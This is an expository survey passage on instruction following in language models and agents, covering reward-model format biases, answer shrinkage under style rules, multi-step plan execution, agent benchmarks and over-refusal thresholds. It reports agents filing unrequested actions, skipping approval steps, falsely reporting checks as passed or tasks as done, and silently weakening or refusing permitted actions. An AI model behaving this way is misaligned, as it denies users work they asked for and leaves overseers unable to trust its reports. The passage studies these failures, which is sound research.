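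A weak reward model also doesn't always produce a weak trained model. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting model. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the researchers' benchmark produced models that did about equally well on nine general tasks, if the reward model and the trained model had the same lineage and similar training prompts.

### Length, lists and bold type

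Reward models respond to how an answer looks. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model and found that longer ones tended to get higher scores. That alone doesn't prove a bias, because longer answers may contain more information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

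Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated form from content by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature and leave the rest alone. One rewrite turned a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. They then reversed each rewrite to produce the comparison answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both versions. Four reward models and three general models used as judges preferred the list version 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time.

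People mostly liked the lists too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Favoring lists therefore fairly reflects what people want when they haven't specified a format. It becomes a problem when the developer has asked for plain prose and the reward model still adds points for a list.

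The same study found some of this preference in the training data. When only one of two answers had a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5 percent of the time. Reward models trained on those data preferred lists far more consistently. The human and reward-model figures come from different sets of answers, so they don't measure the amplification exactly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the data, as the formula would predict.

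Very little biased data is enough to make a reward model favour a particular format. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), researchers added examples that favoured lists until they made up 0.7 percent of a reward model's training data, and its preference for lists rose from 51 to 77.5 percent. With 0.7 percent of examples favouring bold type, another reward model preferred bold answers 88 percent of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes exclamation marks among the features that reward models can favour, and gives "Sure!" as an example.

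Removing a reward model's length bias is harder than finding it. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore aims only to stop length from making a wrong answer beat a right one, not to make the reward model ignore length. It uses maths answers, which can be lengthened without becoming wrong. Answers can also grow longer without a learned reward model. Some trainers reward answers for meeting a list of criteria. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case where 90.2 percent of the weight went to things an answer had to include, and longer answers met more of these criteria.

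If these biases carry over to training, models are most likely to break constraints that oppose them, such as "at most 100 words" or "no bullet points". They should be less likely to break a minimum length. Bharadwaj and colleagues can't confirm this, because most of their prompts were ordinary questions with no rule about format.

### When a banned comma halves the answer

The formula predicts that a model will break a constraint when a better-looking answer requires it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found instead that the models they tested mostly followed the constraints but wrote much less.

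The experiment used 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview, and added a one-sentence rule to each, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." Six rules each banned one thing: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or linking words such as "however". Two more rules combined bans. A judging model then received the answers with and without the rule side by side, in random order, and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic.

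The table shows the average change in that rating across the eight rules, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column gives the same measure for the base version of the model, if the researchers tested one.

| Instruction-tuned model | Change in comprehensiveness (%) | Answer without the rule rated higher (%) | Change in the base version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | −17.4 | 78.1 | −11 |
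| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.9 | 97.5 | −8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −31.0 | 99.1 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −34.7 | 99.4 | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | −37.7 | 95.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | −37.9 | 99.1 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48.1 | 99.7 | +7 |

Among the single bans, banning commas caused the largest losses, at 71 percent for Qwen2.5 and 42 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Banning lists caused the smallest, at 18 and 15 percent. A preference for lists in the judge can't be the main cause of the losses, because the ban on lists should then have caused the largest ones. Such a preference could still have inflated the losses, since the judge's instructions mentioned structured explanation as part of comprehensiveness.

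Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches a model a small set of templates for good answers, and that the model falls back on a minimal answer when a rule blocks a common token the templates need. The result for semicolons doesn't fit this well. An explanation of photosynthesis hardly needs a semicolon, yet banning them led to a drop of about 42 percent for Qwen2.5 and about 33 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The models may instead be reacting to any unusual style rule, perhaps because such rules came with short answers in their training.

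More realistic rules had similar effects. When the prompt told Qwen2.5 to skip openers such as "Certainly!" and start with the substance, its answers shrank from an average of 448 words to 113 and became 40.4 percent less comprehensive. Llama 3.1 8B's answers became 17.6 percent less comprehensive. A request for a strictly professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 20 percent for Qwen2.5 and 13 percent for Llama. The server agent's developer gave it a rule much like the one against openers, although a two-field report contains little detail that could be cut.

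A judge that sees only one answer at a time would miss most of this drop. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same judge's ratings fell by 3.5 percent on average when it saw single answers, and by 23.4 percent when it compared answers side by side. The short answers were correct and clear, so they looked fine until the judge saw them next to longer ones.

### How much content was lost

Shorter answers are not always worse, so ten people with scientific or technical training compared 960 pairs of answers from three models, without knowing which answer came from a prompt with a rule. With the rule, their ratings of comprehensiveness fell by 17.4 percent for Mistral, 27.0 percent for Llama and 46.9 percent for Qwen2.5, close to the judging models' results. Ratings for content, such as coverage and helpfulness, fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings for conciseness and readability.

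The drop in conciseness ratings is surprising because the constrained answers were much shorter. Under the rating guide, a short answer with little content counted as empty rather than concise, which may explain part of the drop. Raters may also have given answers they liked less lower marks on every scale, in which case the six ratings are not independent evidence.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to extract 11 to 20 claims from each unconstrained answer and check which of them appeared in the constrained one. On average, 49.8 percent did. The breakdown by rule suggests that two of the three models changed which claims they made rather than simply making fewer. When Mistral was told not to use lists, its answers were slightly longer but contained only 59 percent of the original claims. Under the same rule, Llama's answers kept 92.5 percent of their length and 59 percent of the claims. When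 a ban on commas cut Llama's answers to about half their length, they still kept 55 percent of the claims.

Much of the apparent loss for Llama and Mistral may therefore be ordinary variation, since two answers to the same question rarely make all the same points. Comparing two unconstrained answers would settle this, but the study reports no such comparison. Qwen2.5 did lose a lot of content, keeping 56 percent of its claims when it had to answer without lists and 34 percent when it had to answer without commas.

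### Whether the models could have written more

The models may have written short answers because they couldn't write long ones without commas. To test this, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let three models answer freely and then rewrite the answer to follow the rule. When Qwen2.5 was asked to explain how vaccines work without using the word "the", it wrote 55 words. When it could answer freely first, it wrote 402 words, and its rewrite had 323.

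| Model | Length kept when answering under the rule | Length kept when rewriting a free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Llama and Mistral could evidently write long answers under the rules. Qwen2.5 reached only 40 percent of the original length without commas, probably in part because it lacked the ability to write more. The test covered ten requests and two rules, and it measured length rather than quality. The rewriting prompt also included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the original prompt did not. A single prompt for a comprehensive answer without commas might have recovered much of the length too.

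The researchers call this a planning failure, and they looked for the plan inside the model. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and fitted a linear formula to predict the answer's length from it. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than guessing the average length every time. The best results for five tuned models ranged from 0.51 to 0.94. For two base models, $R^2$ was negative, which is worse than guessing the average.

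A tuned model's hidden state therefore contains information about how long the answer will be. But two thirds of the prompts included a rule that shortened the answers, so a probe could predict length well just by detecting the rule. This also partly explains why $R^2$ was higher for models whose answers shrank more, since the presence of a rule predicts length best where rules change length most.

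The negative results for base models are weak evidence as well. They come from 30 samples, compared with 120 for the tuned models. A base model also has no strong tendency to stop after answering the question, so its output length may be close to arbitrary.

Another test gives better evidence that the short answers are a learned habit. The researchers measured how surprising each answer was to the base version of the model. If the tuned models were falling back on likely text, the short answers should have been less surprising than the rewritten long ones. They were more surprising for Qwen2.5 and Llama, but less surprising for Mistral.

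### Base models under the same rules

The base versions lost less than the tuned ones in all three families. The difference is very large for Qwen2.5 and much smaller for Mistral, where the tuned model lost 17 percent and the base model 11. The base version of Mistral still did worse under seven of the eight rules, and the base version of Llama under six, so "no systematic loss" is a fair description of the Qwen2.5 base model but understates the losses of the other two.

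The comparison is also incomplete because Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report how often tuned models obeyed the rules (more than 90 percent of the time in most cases), but not how often base models did. A ban on commas should not lower the ratings of a base model that ignores it. Base models also started with lower ratings, around 6 out of 10 compared with 8 or 9, so their ratings had less room to fall.

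*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) used constrained decoding, which enforces the format directly and so doesn't depend on the model's obedience. Across 11 models, base models often did better with the constraint than without it, while tuned models often did worse on generation tasks but held steady on classification. According to the paper, the decoder pushed tuned models away from the natural wording they would otherwise produce and into structures they were less confident about.

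That supports the idea that tuning ties a model's competence to a certain form of answer. But part of the contrast has a simpler explanation. Base models produce extra text, so a grammar that cuts it off can improve their scores. Tuned models already stop and answer in a usable form, so the grammar has less to fix. Schall and de Melo also found that constrained models gained more from examples in the prompt than unconstrained ones, which suggests that some of the loss comes from unfamiliarity.

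Comparisons between base and tuned models depend on details of the test. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), base models beat tuned ones on school maths when the prompt contained no worked examples. For Llama 3 70B, the gap was almost 33 percentage points, and it shrank to about 4 with eight worked examples. Each model had 20 tries per problem, but the base models started each try with a different first token, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling. This difference in sampling could explain part of the gap. On another set of maths problems, Qwen3 14B's base version led by 10.8 points with one grading program and by 0.8 with another.

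Scoring facts and format separately removes some of this confusion. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) does this with 9,045 questions that call for a list, such as which songs by one singer received a certain nomination. One score counts the right items wherever they appear in the answer, another checks only whether the list has the required form, and a third requires both. Across the models compared, thinking before answering always improved factual accuracy, but its effect on format varied with the model family. A model can therefore get better at a task without getting better at following the format, which a single score would hide.

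### Which stage of training is responsible

Even a perfect comparison between a base model and its tuned version would test post-training as a whole. Munjal and colleagues say their study can't separate the effects of the data, the training method and the formatting conventions. The studies of commas and of constrained decoding have the same limitation. If tuned models give short answers under odd rules, they could have learned to do so from example answers, without a reward model.

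None of these studies tests one model on the same constraints after each training stage, which researchers would need to do before blaming preference training for missed constraints. Malik and colleagues report one general comparison for Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks after training on example answers and 60.3 after training on preferences as well. Preference training helped overall, but the average could have risen even if the model got worse at following a particular kind of rule.

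*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) comes closer by measuring style at several checkpoints. Han started from Qwen3.8-27B, which already answered requests in long, list-filled replies, so it was not a base model in the usual sense. The first stage trained it on 519 short, plain example answers. Another stage used 2,757 preference pairs about safety, and a third taught it to include the warnings that Korean rules for selling investments require.

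| | Start | After style examples | After safety preferences | After investment warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with bullet points | 97.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Median length in characters | at least 1,329 | 152 | 165 | 204 |
| Answers with stray non-Korean text | 9.1% | 4.9% | 20.7% | 6.3% |

Training on example answers accounted for nearly all of the change in length and list use. A few hundred examples, without comparisons or a reward model, removed a habit that had appeared in almost every reply. Strong habits of form can therefore come from the first stage of post-training, which is evidence against assuming by default that preference training causes them. The preference stage barely changed the style, but stray non-Korean text was four times as common at that checkpoint, although safety training was unrelated to it. These measurements used no system prompt or style rule,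 so they show how defaults change but not whether the new defaults would override an instruction.

Shorter answers also left things out, much as they did in the study of banned commas. After the style training, the model included the investment warnings without being asked about 22 percentage points less often. When Han assigned the same lengths to both models, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points for answers of 400 characters or more and vanished at 200 characters or fewer, so most of the loss came from length. But training aimed at the warnings raised their rate by 60 to 82 points at every assigned length, so a model can learn to keep the important content in a short answer. Han could not confirm which checkpoint had produced each set of answers in this part of the study, so the results need to be replicated.

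Han also reports that stray foreign script kept appearing in the original model's Korean answers while it was writing training data. Adding "do not write in Chinese" to the prompt did not change the rate, but blocking some 95,000 tokens in the decoder lowered it from 17.1 percent to zero. This could be a trained preference overriding the instruction, or equally a slip between languages that the model learned from its original training text. Han's experiment doesn't show which.

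## Carrying out a plan of many steps

Many of an agent's instructions cover a series of actions rather than a single answer, as a ban on commas does. The server agent's developer has already chosen the steps and their order, so the agent only has to execute them. Tests that supply the plan in this way separate errors in execution from errors in planning. When an agent makes its own plan, a poor result can come from either, and a score for the finished task won't show which.

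### How small errors add up

The formula for meeting several constraints at once also applies to the steps of a plan. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, where $p$ is its chance of getting each step right. At 99 percent per step, it completes 100 steps only 37 percent of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Setting $p^n$ equal to a success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the longest plan that the agent completes that often:

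$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, this half-success length is about 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show how much small gains per step matter over a long task. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent would look minor on a test of single steps, but it raises the half-success length from 69 steps to 693.

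The formula underestimates the chance of success for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that one mistake makes the next more likely, and this effect makes the formula overestimate the chance of success.

Their experiment removed the need to plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers measured accuracy per turn by checking whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

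Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models answered without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was 99 percent accurate on every turn would have reached turn 69 before its chance fell below 50 percent.

### Why one mistake leads to another

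To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with an invented history and controlled the share of errors in it. Even after an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a long prompt does some harm by itself. Errors in the history lowered it further. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors.

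The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from learning to predict the next token, since a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. If so, the failure starts in pretraining, before the model is trained on preferred answers.

Post-training may even stop earlier errors from lowering accuracy. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, partly through reinforcement learning, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a fully correct one. Reinforcement learning may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. The models may also work out each turn afresh because the software deletes old reasoning from the prompt. The reasoning that the researchers inspected never referred to earlier answers.

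Deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason, while telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. But most agents can't discard their earlier turns. The server agent, for example, needs the process number from its first call to make its third.

Reasoning also lets a model execute more steps in one turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, none of the large models they tried could handle more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 steps.

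The size of the effect in Sinha and colleagues' main test is weak evidence of how often a current agent will fail in an office or on a server, because the models date from 2025 and adding known numbers is far simpler than most plans. The sum has one correct next step, and in theory a model can do many of the additions in parallel. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in simulated household tasks, web shopping and general research questions, so it isn't limited to arithmetic.

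### A customer, a policy and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on procedures that depend on what a customer says. The benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change a database of orders or flights.

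In one of the 115 retail tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to explain the choice and say how much money each option would save. The customer's hidden instructions are to pick the option that saves more, so only one outcome is correct. A program compares the final database with that outcome and checks that the agent mentioned both amounts.

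A company with thousands of customers needs an agent that succeeds every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed. If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a 75 percent success rate. Of the 70 possible groups of four runs, 15 contain only successes, so its pass^4 is 21 percent. The older measure pass@4 counts a group if at least one run succeeds, so this agent's pass@4 is 100 percent.

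In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 percent of single runs on the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25 percent. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2 percent ($0.61^8$). The agent must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely on others. A developer could perhaps identify the tasks it handles reliably and send the rest to people.

Current models have little room left to improve on the older tasks. Sierra reports in *τ-knowledge* that leading models routinely pass more than 80 percent of airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first try. *Tau2 Telecom*, a list of scores compiled by the aggregator LLM Stats, has Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3 percent on the telecom tasks.

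Older scores are hard to compare with these because some tasks contained errors and some agents had seen the answers. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* corrected expected actions and resolved ambiguities after outside audits, including one by Amazon. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of examples contained tasks from the test.

In March 2026, Sierra added a harder set of banking tasks, in which the policy is spread over 698 documents. Each task takes 9.5 tool calls on average, and some take 33. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5 percent of tasks on the first try, and its pass^4 was 9.3 percent. Even when the agent received the right documents, the best success rate was about 40 percent, so most failures had causes other than document search. GPT-5.5 later passed 37.4 percent on the first try, and its pass^4 was 20.6 percent.

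Dividing pass^4 by the single-run rate gives the chance that an agent will succeed three more times on a task after succeeding once. That chance rose from 36 percent for GPT-5.2 to 55 percent for GPT-5.5, although the models' search tools also changed between the two tests.

*E-Bench* (July 2026), which requires agents to make exact changes to the state of simulated products, found similar inconsistency. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once in three runs on 87.6 percent of tasks, but all three times on 58.8 percent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.0 and 57.6 percent.

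### Breaking a rule and failing a task

An agent can leave the database correct without following the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can process a return without asking the customer for the confirmation the policy requires and still receive a full score. An agent can also follow every rule and still fail, for instance by giving the customer the wrong amount. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore lists policy violations in τ-bench separately from unfinished transactions, wrong information and misunderstood requests.

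Agents sometimes violate instructions by doing too much. Sierra describes agents that carried out the right actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a new card. Sierra says Claude Opus 4.7 did this less than Opus 4.6 but gives no figures. Such a difference between versions would be consistent with a tendency that comes from training and that developers can adjust.

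To catch skipped checks, a benchmark has to score the procedure as well as the result. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for services such as banking, healthcare and driving licences. For example, an agent may have to verify that someone is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test before it books a driving test. Which conditions are met varies between test cases, so the agent should sometimes refuse the booking.

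The same rules appear as text in the agent's prompt and as code in the scoring program. A run passes only if the agent took no forbidden action, left the database in the right state, and made every required check before acting. Because of the last requirement, an agent that skips a check fails even if it happens to guess right.

The first version of the paper, *AgentOrca* (2025), reports results on 663 tasks for models that are now old. GPT-4o passed 69 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 31 percent. On the healthcare tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 92 percent and GPT-4o 74 percent, but DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, passed only 55 percent. Pass rates fell when the rules were more complex or the user urged the agent to ignore them, to as low as 25 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in healthcare.

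### When a coding agent has its own way of working

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how agents depart from a prescribed plan. The researchers examined 21,120 runs in which the program SWE-agent tried to fix reported bugs in real software, using GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and test the patch.

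A program labelled each action with its phase and calculated three fractions for each run. The first is the share of planned phases that appeared, the second is the share that appeared in the right order, and the third falls when the agent adds phases that were not in the plan. The overall score is the cube root of their product. A run that only finds the code and patches it scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall. A skipped phase therefore lowers two of the three fractions, and extra tests lower the third even though a programmer might welcome them.

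The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often left phases out or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

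Runs that fixed the bug tended to follow the plan more closely than failed runs, but the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini's failed runs were slightly more compliant, probably because the model followed the plan more closely on hard bugs.

When the researchers removed the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still went through most of its phases and fixed only slightly fewer bugs. The DeepSeek models often just found the code and patched it. DeepSeek-R1's success rate dropped substantially without the plan, although it had followed the plan less than the others. A plan can therefore help even an agent that only partly follows it.

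The researchers attribute these differences to workflows that the models learned in training. When the researchers left the reproduction phase out of the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still often wrote a reproduction test. But leaving a step out of a plan does not forbid it, so this is weak evidence that the models followed a habit instead of an instruction.

Changing the order of the phases is a better test of whether an agent follows the plan. When the plan told the agent to patch the code before writing the reproduction test, Devstral-small still tended to write the test first, as it would have without the plan. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, as instructed, but it had also tended to do so without a plan.

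The scores for this plan need some caution because the study counts a new test as reproduction only if it comes before the first change to the code. An agent that obediently wrote the test after the patch would get credit for validation but appear to have skipped reproduction. The study also does not compare any model before and after post-training, so the claim about where the workflows came from is inferred from the models' behaviour.

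### Whether leaving the plan helped

Departing from the plan sometimes helped. After allowing for random variation, Liu and colleagues found 4 to 16 bugs per model that the model fixed only when it had no plan. In these cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. But the model may have known the fix from its training data, so its success isn't clear evidence of good judgment.

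Changes to the plan were more often harmful. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, which normally gave it a chance to catch a bad patch. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when the plan required it to run the project's existing tests first, perhaps because the tests' long output distracted it from the bug. It fixed 196 bugs instead of 191 when the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, but that difference could be due to random variation.

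They also conclude that a bad plan is worse than no plan. Part of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, which started writing its tool calls as plain text when the plan changed. It did this on 349 of 497 bugs when the plan left out the step of reproducing the bug, and on 413 when the plan asked for a summary of the changes at the end. Many of these runs stopped because the software could not read the calls, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would have followed the new plan.

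Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, and DeepSeek-V3 also followed the plan more closely. So some violations probably occur because the plan loses influence as the prompt fills with code and error messages. A reminder should help less when a model skips a phase out of firm habit.

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the model's memory by turning a procedure into executable pseudo-code. A program keeps track of the current step and shows the model the part it needs. That could keep an agent from losing its place, though the model still has to interpret each step correctly.

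Compliance was 13 percent lower on a second, harder set of bugs, where the agents gave up on reproduction tests more often. That comparison used only 31 bugs. All four models also have successors, so these rates may not apply to current coding agents.

In a more recent set of 32 reviews from *AgentLens* (2026), at least 15 found that a coding agent had skipped or merged steps, started editing too early, or failed to stop where it was supposed to wait for approval. One agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. At least 10 reviews described verification problems, such as agents running narrower checks than requested or reporting that all checks had passed when some had failed.

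### Reporting a step that failed

A false report of success can do more harm than the failed step itself, because the user then has no reason to intervene. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied only how models report failures. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool call had already failed, for instance because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. The model saw the request and the error and had to reply to the user.

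Six models answered each task twice under each of three system prompts. The first asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also told the model to disclose the limitation and not to claim anything it had not observed. The third required a report with four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table shows how often human annotators found that a reply falsely claimed success.

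| Model | Ordinary prompt (%) | Told to be transparent (%) | Four-field report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Nvidia Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| All six | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

The share of replies with invented details, such as the contents of a file the model had never seen, also fell, from 28.3 percent under the ordinary prompt to 14.3 percent with the transparency instruction and 0.8 percent with the four-field report. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9 to 98.8 percent with the four-field report, so the models did not avoid false claims simply by refusing to help.

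Claude, GPT and Nemotron made nearly all their false claims in response to two kinds of request. The rate reached 85 percent when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and false claims were also common when the user pressed the model to conceal the failure. They were close to zero when the request was neutral, urgent, or mentioned an expected answer. The average of 22.8 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often agents lie about failures in ordinary work.

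In such cases, the model may be following the user's instruction too closely. A forced choice works much like a schema that has no value for "unknown". The four-field report has a place to record the failure, which may explain part of its success. The server agent's two-field report doesn't, so its developer might want to add a field for errors.

Zhu and colleagues can't tell which part of the four-field prompt made the difference, because its wording, rules and structure all changed together. Annotators could often recognize replies to that prompt by their format, and the study reports no second set of ratings to check theirs against. The researchers tested no successful tool calls, so they don't know whether the prompt would make models report failures that didn't happen. Most tasks had a single step, so the study doesn't show how well a model reports one failure in the middle of a long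 plan.

### Carrying out a strategy of its own

Agents look more dependable when they carry out plans they chose themselves. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 runs in which agents had ten hours to post-train a small language model. The agents prepared data, trained the model, tested it, fixed faults and submitted the result. On average, they improved the model on all seven benchmarks. In one run, Claude Code raised the model's score on school maths from 10 to 65 percent within four hours.

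The researchers' phrase "reliable execution" needs some qualification. Only 900 of the runs contained a command that verifiably started training. In preliminary runs for a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave widely varying results or let test questions into the training data, so the researchers used the older Opus 4.6.

Once training began, the agents rarely changed strategy, defined as the training method, the source of the data and the sequence of stages. They changed any of these in only 74 of 3,557 successive training attempts (2.1 percent). The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually adjusted all of the model's weights, while Codex usually trained only a small set of parameters. Even on competition maths, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent changed strategy in more than 10.6 percent of attempts.

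These runs are evidence against the idea that agents fail at long plans mainly because they lose track of what they are doing. An agent that can train, test and repair a model for hours can evidently keep to a course of action. The runs don't test whether agents obey somebody else's plan, because the agents were following their own preferences.

In a later experiment, a second agent reviewed the partly trained models and suggested improvements. The main agent adopted all 22 suggestions that fitted its current strategy, such as new training settings, and none of the 21 that would have changed it. On one benchmark, it wrote a program for reinforcement learning, as the reviewer had recommended, but never ran it.

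The agent kept its default strategy despite repeated suggestions, but it switched when a person told it to partway through a run, and it even extended the unfamiliar method on its own. After switching, it scored higher on all three benchmarks tested than when it continued from the same point with its default strategy, by up to 17.4 points.

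## When trained caution overrides an instruction to take a risk

A single instruction from a person was enough to make a coding agent switch from its default strategy. Caution may be harder to override, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training can also make a model refuse requests that are only risky.

Suppose the nightly report job, process 4127, keeps running after a gentle stop. The user tells the server agent to force-stop it and adds that losing tonight's report is fine. The system prompt allows this and rules out asking for confirmation. A faithful agent saves the log and calls `stop_process` with "force".

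### Four ways to avoid a permitted action

The agent could refuse, which the user would notice at once. It could ask again whether the user is sure, but if the user has gone home, the job stays stuck until morning. It could try a weaker version of the task by calling `stop_process` with "gentle" again, which has already failed. Or it could silently do something else, such as pausing the job and reporting it as stopped. The final report has only two fields, so a user who doesn't read the tool calls could mistake this for success.

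Benchmarks group these responses differently. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as over-refusal if the agent needlessly refuses a permitted task or adds restrictions that seriously impair it. The over-refusal rate can therefore include weakened actions as well as refusals.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. An agent that asks which of two files the user means can't continue without an answer, while one that asks whether it may delete the file has the facts it needs and is asking for approval. Only the second question is a sign of caution, and it counts as over-refusal only if the user had already approved the deletion.

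### When a risk is worth taking

A simple rule shows when caution is excessive. Let $p$ be the probability that the action would do harm or break a rule, $H$ the cost of wrongly acting, and $R$ the cost of wrongly refusing. Acting has an expected cost of $pH$, and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)R$. The agent should act if

$$pH < (1-p)R, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{R}{R+H}.$$

If wrongly acting is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing ($H=9$, $R=1$), the threshold is a 10 percent chance of harm. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Refusing at a 5 percent chance of harm is a mistake in the first case but correct in the second. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show that a model is too cautious, because it might reflect a higher weight on the harm than the model's critic uses.

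Asking for confirmation also carries a loss, $C$. If the user's answer always settles whether to act, asking is the best choice when $C$ is lower than both $pH$ and $(1-p)R$, so an agent should ask often when $C$ is small. With $C=0.2$ and the first set of values for $H$ and $R$, the agent should act when $p$ is below about 2 percent, ask when it is between 2 and 80 percent, and refuse above that.

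But when nobody will answer until morning, asking a question delays the task about as much as refusing does. A developer who tells the agent not to ask for confirmation has in effect told it that $C$ is high.

Proof of authorization should change the decision because it changes $p$. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete a customer database, and there is a 20 percent chance that this person isn't allowed to. That is above the 10 percent threshold, so the agent should not delete it. The agent then finds a signed approval in the company's records. If such approvals exist for 95 percent of permitted deletions and 5 percent of forbidden ones, the probability falls to

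$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.013.$$

The agent should delete the database at about 1.3 percent. A user's unverified claim to have approval should change much less, since someone without permission could type it just as easily.

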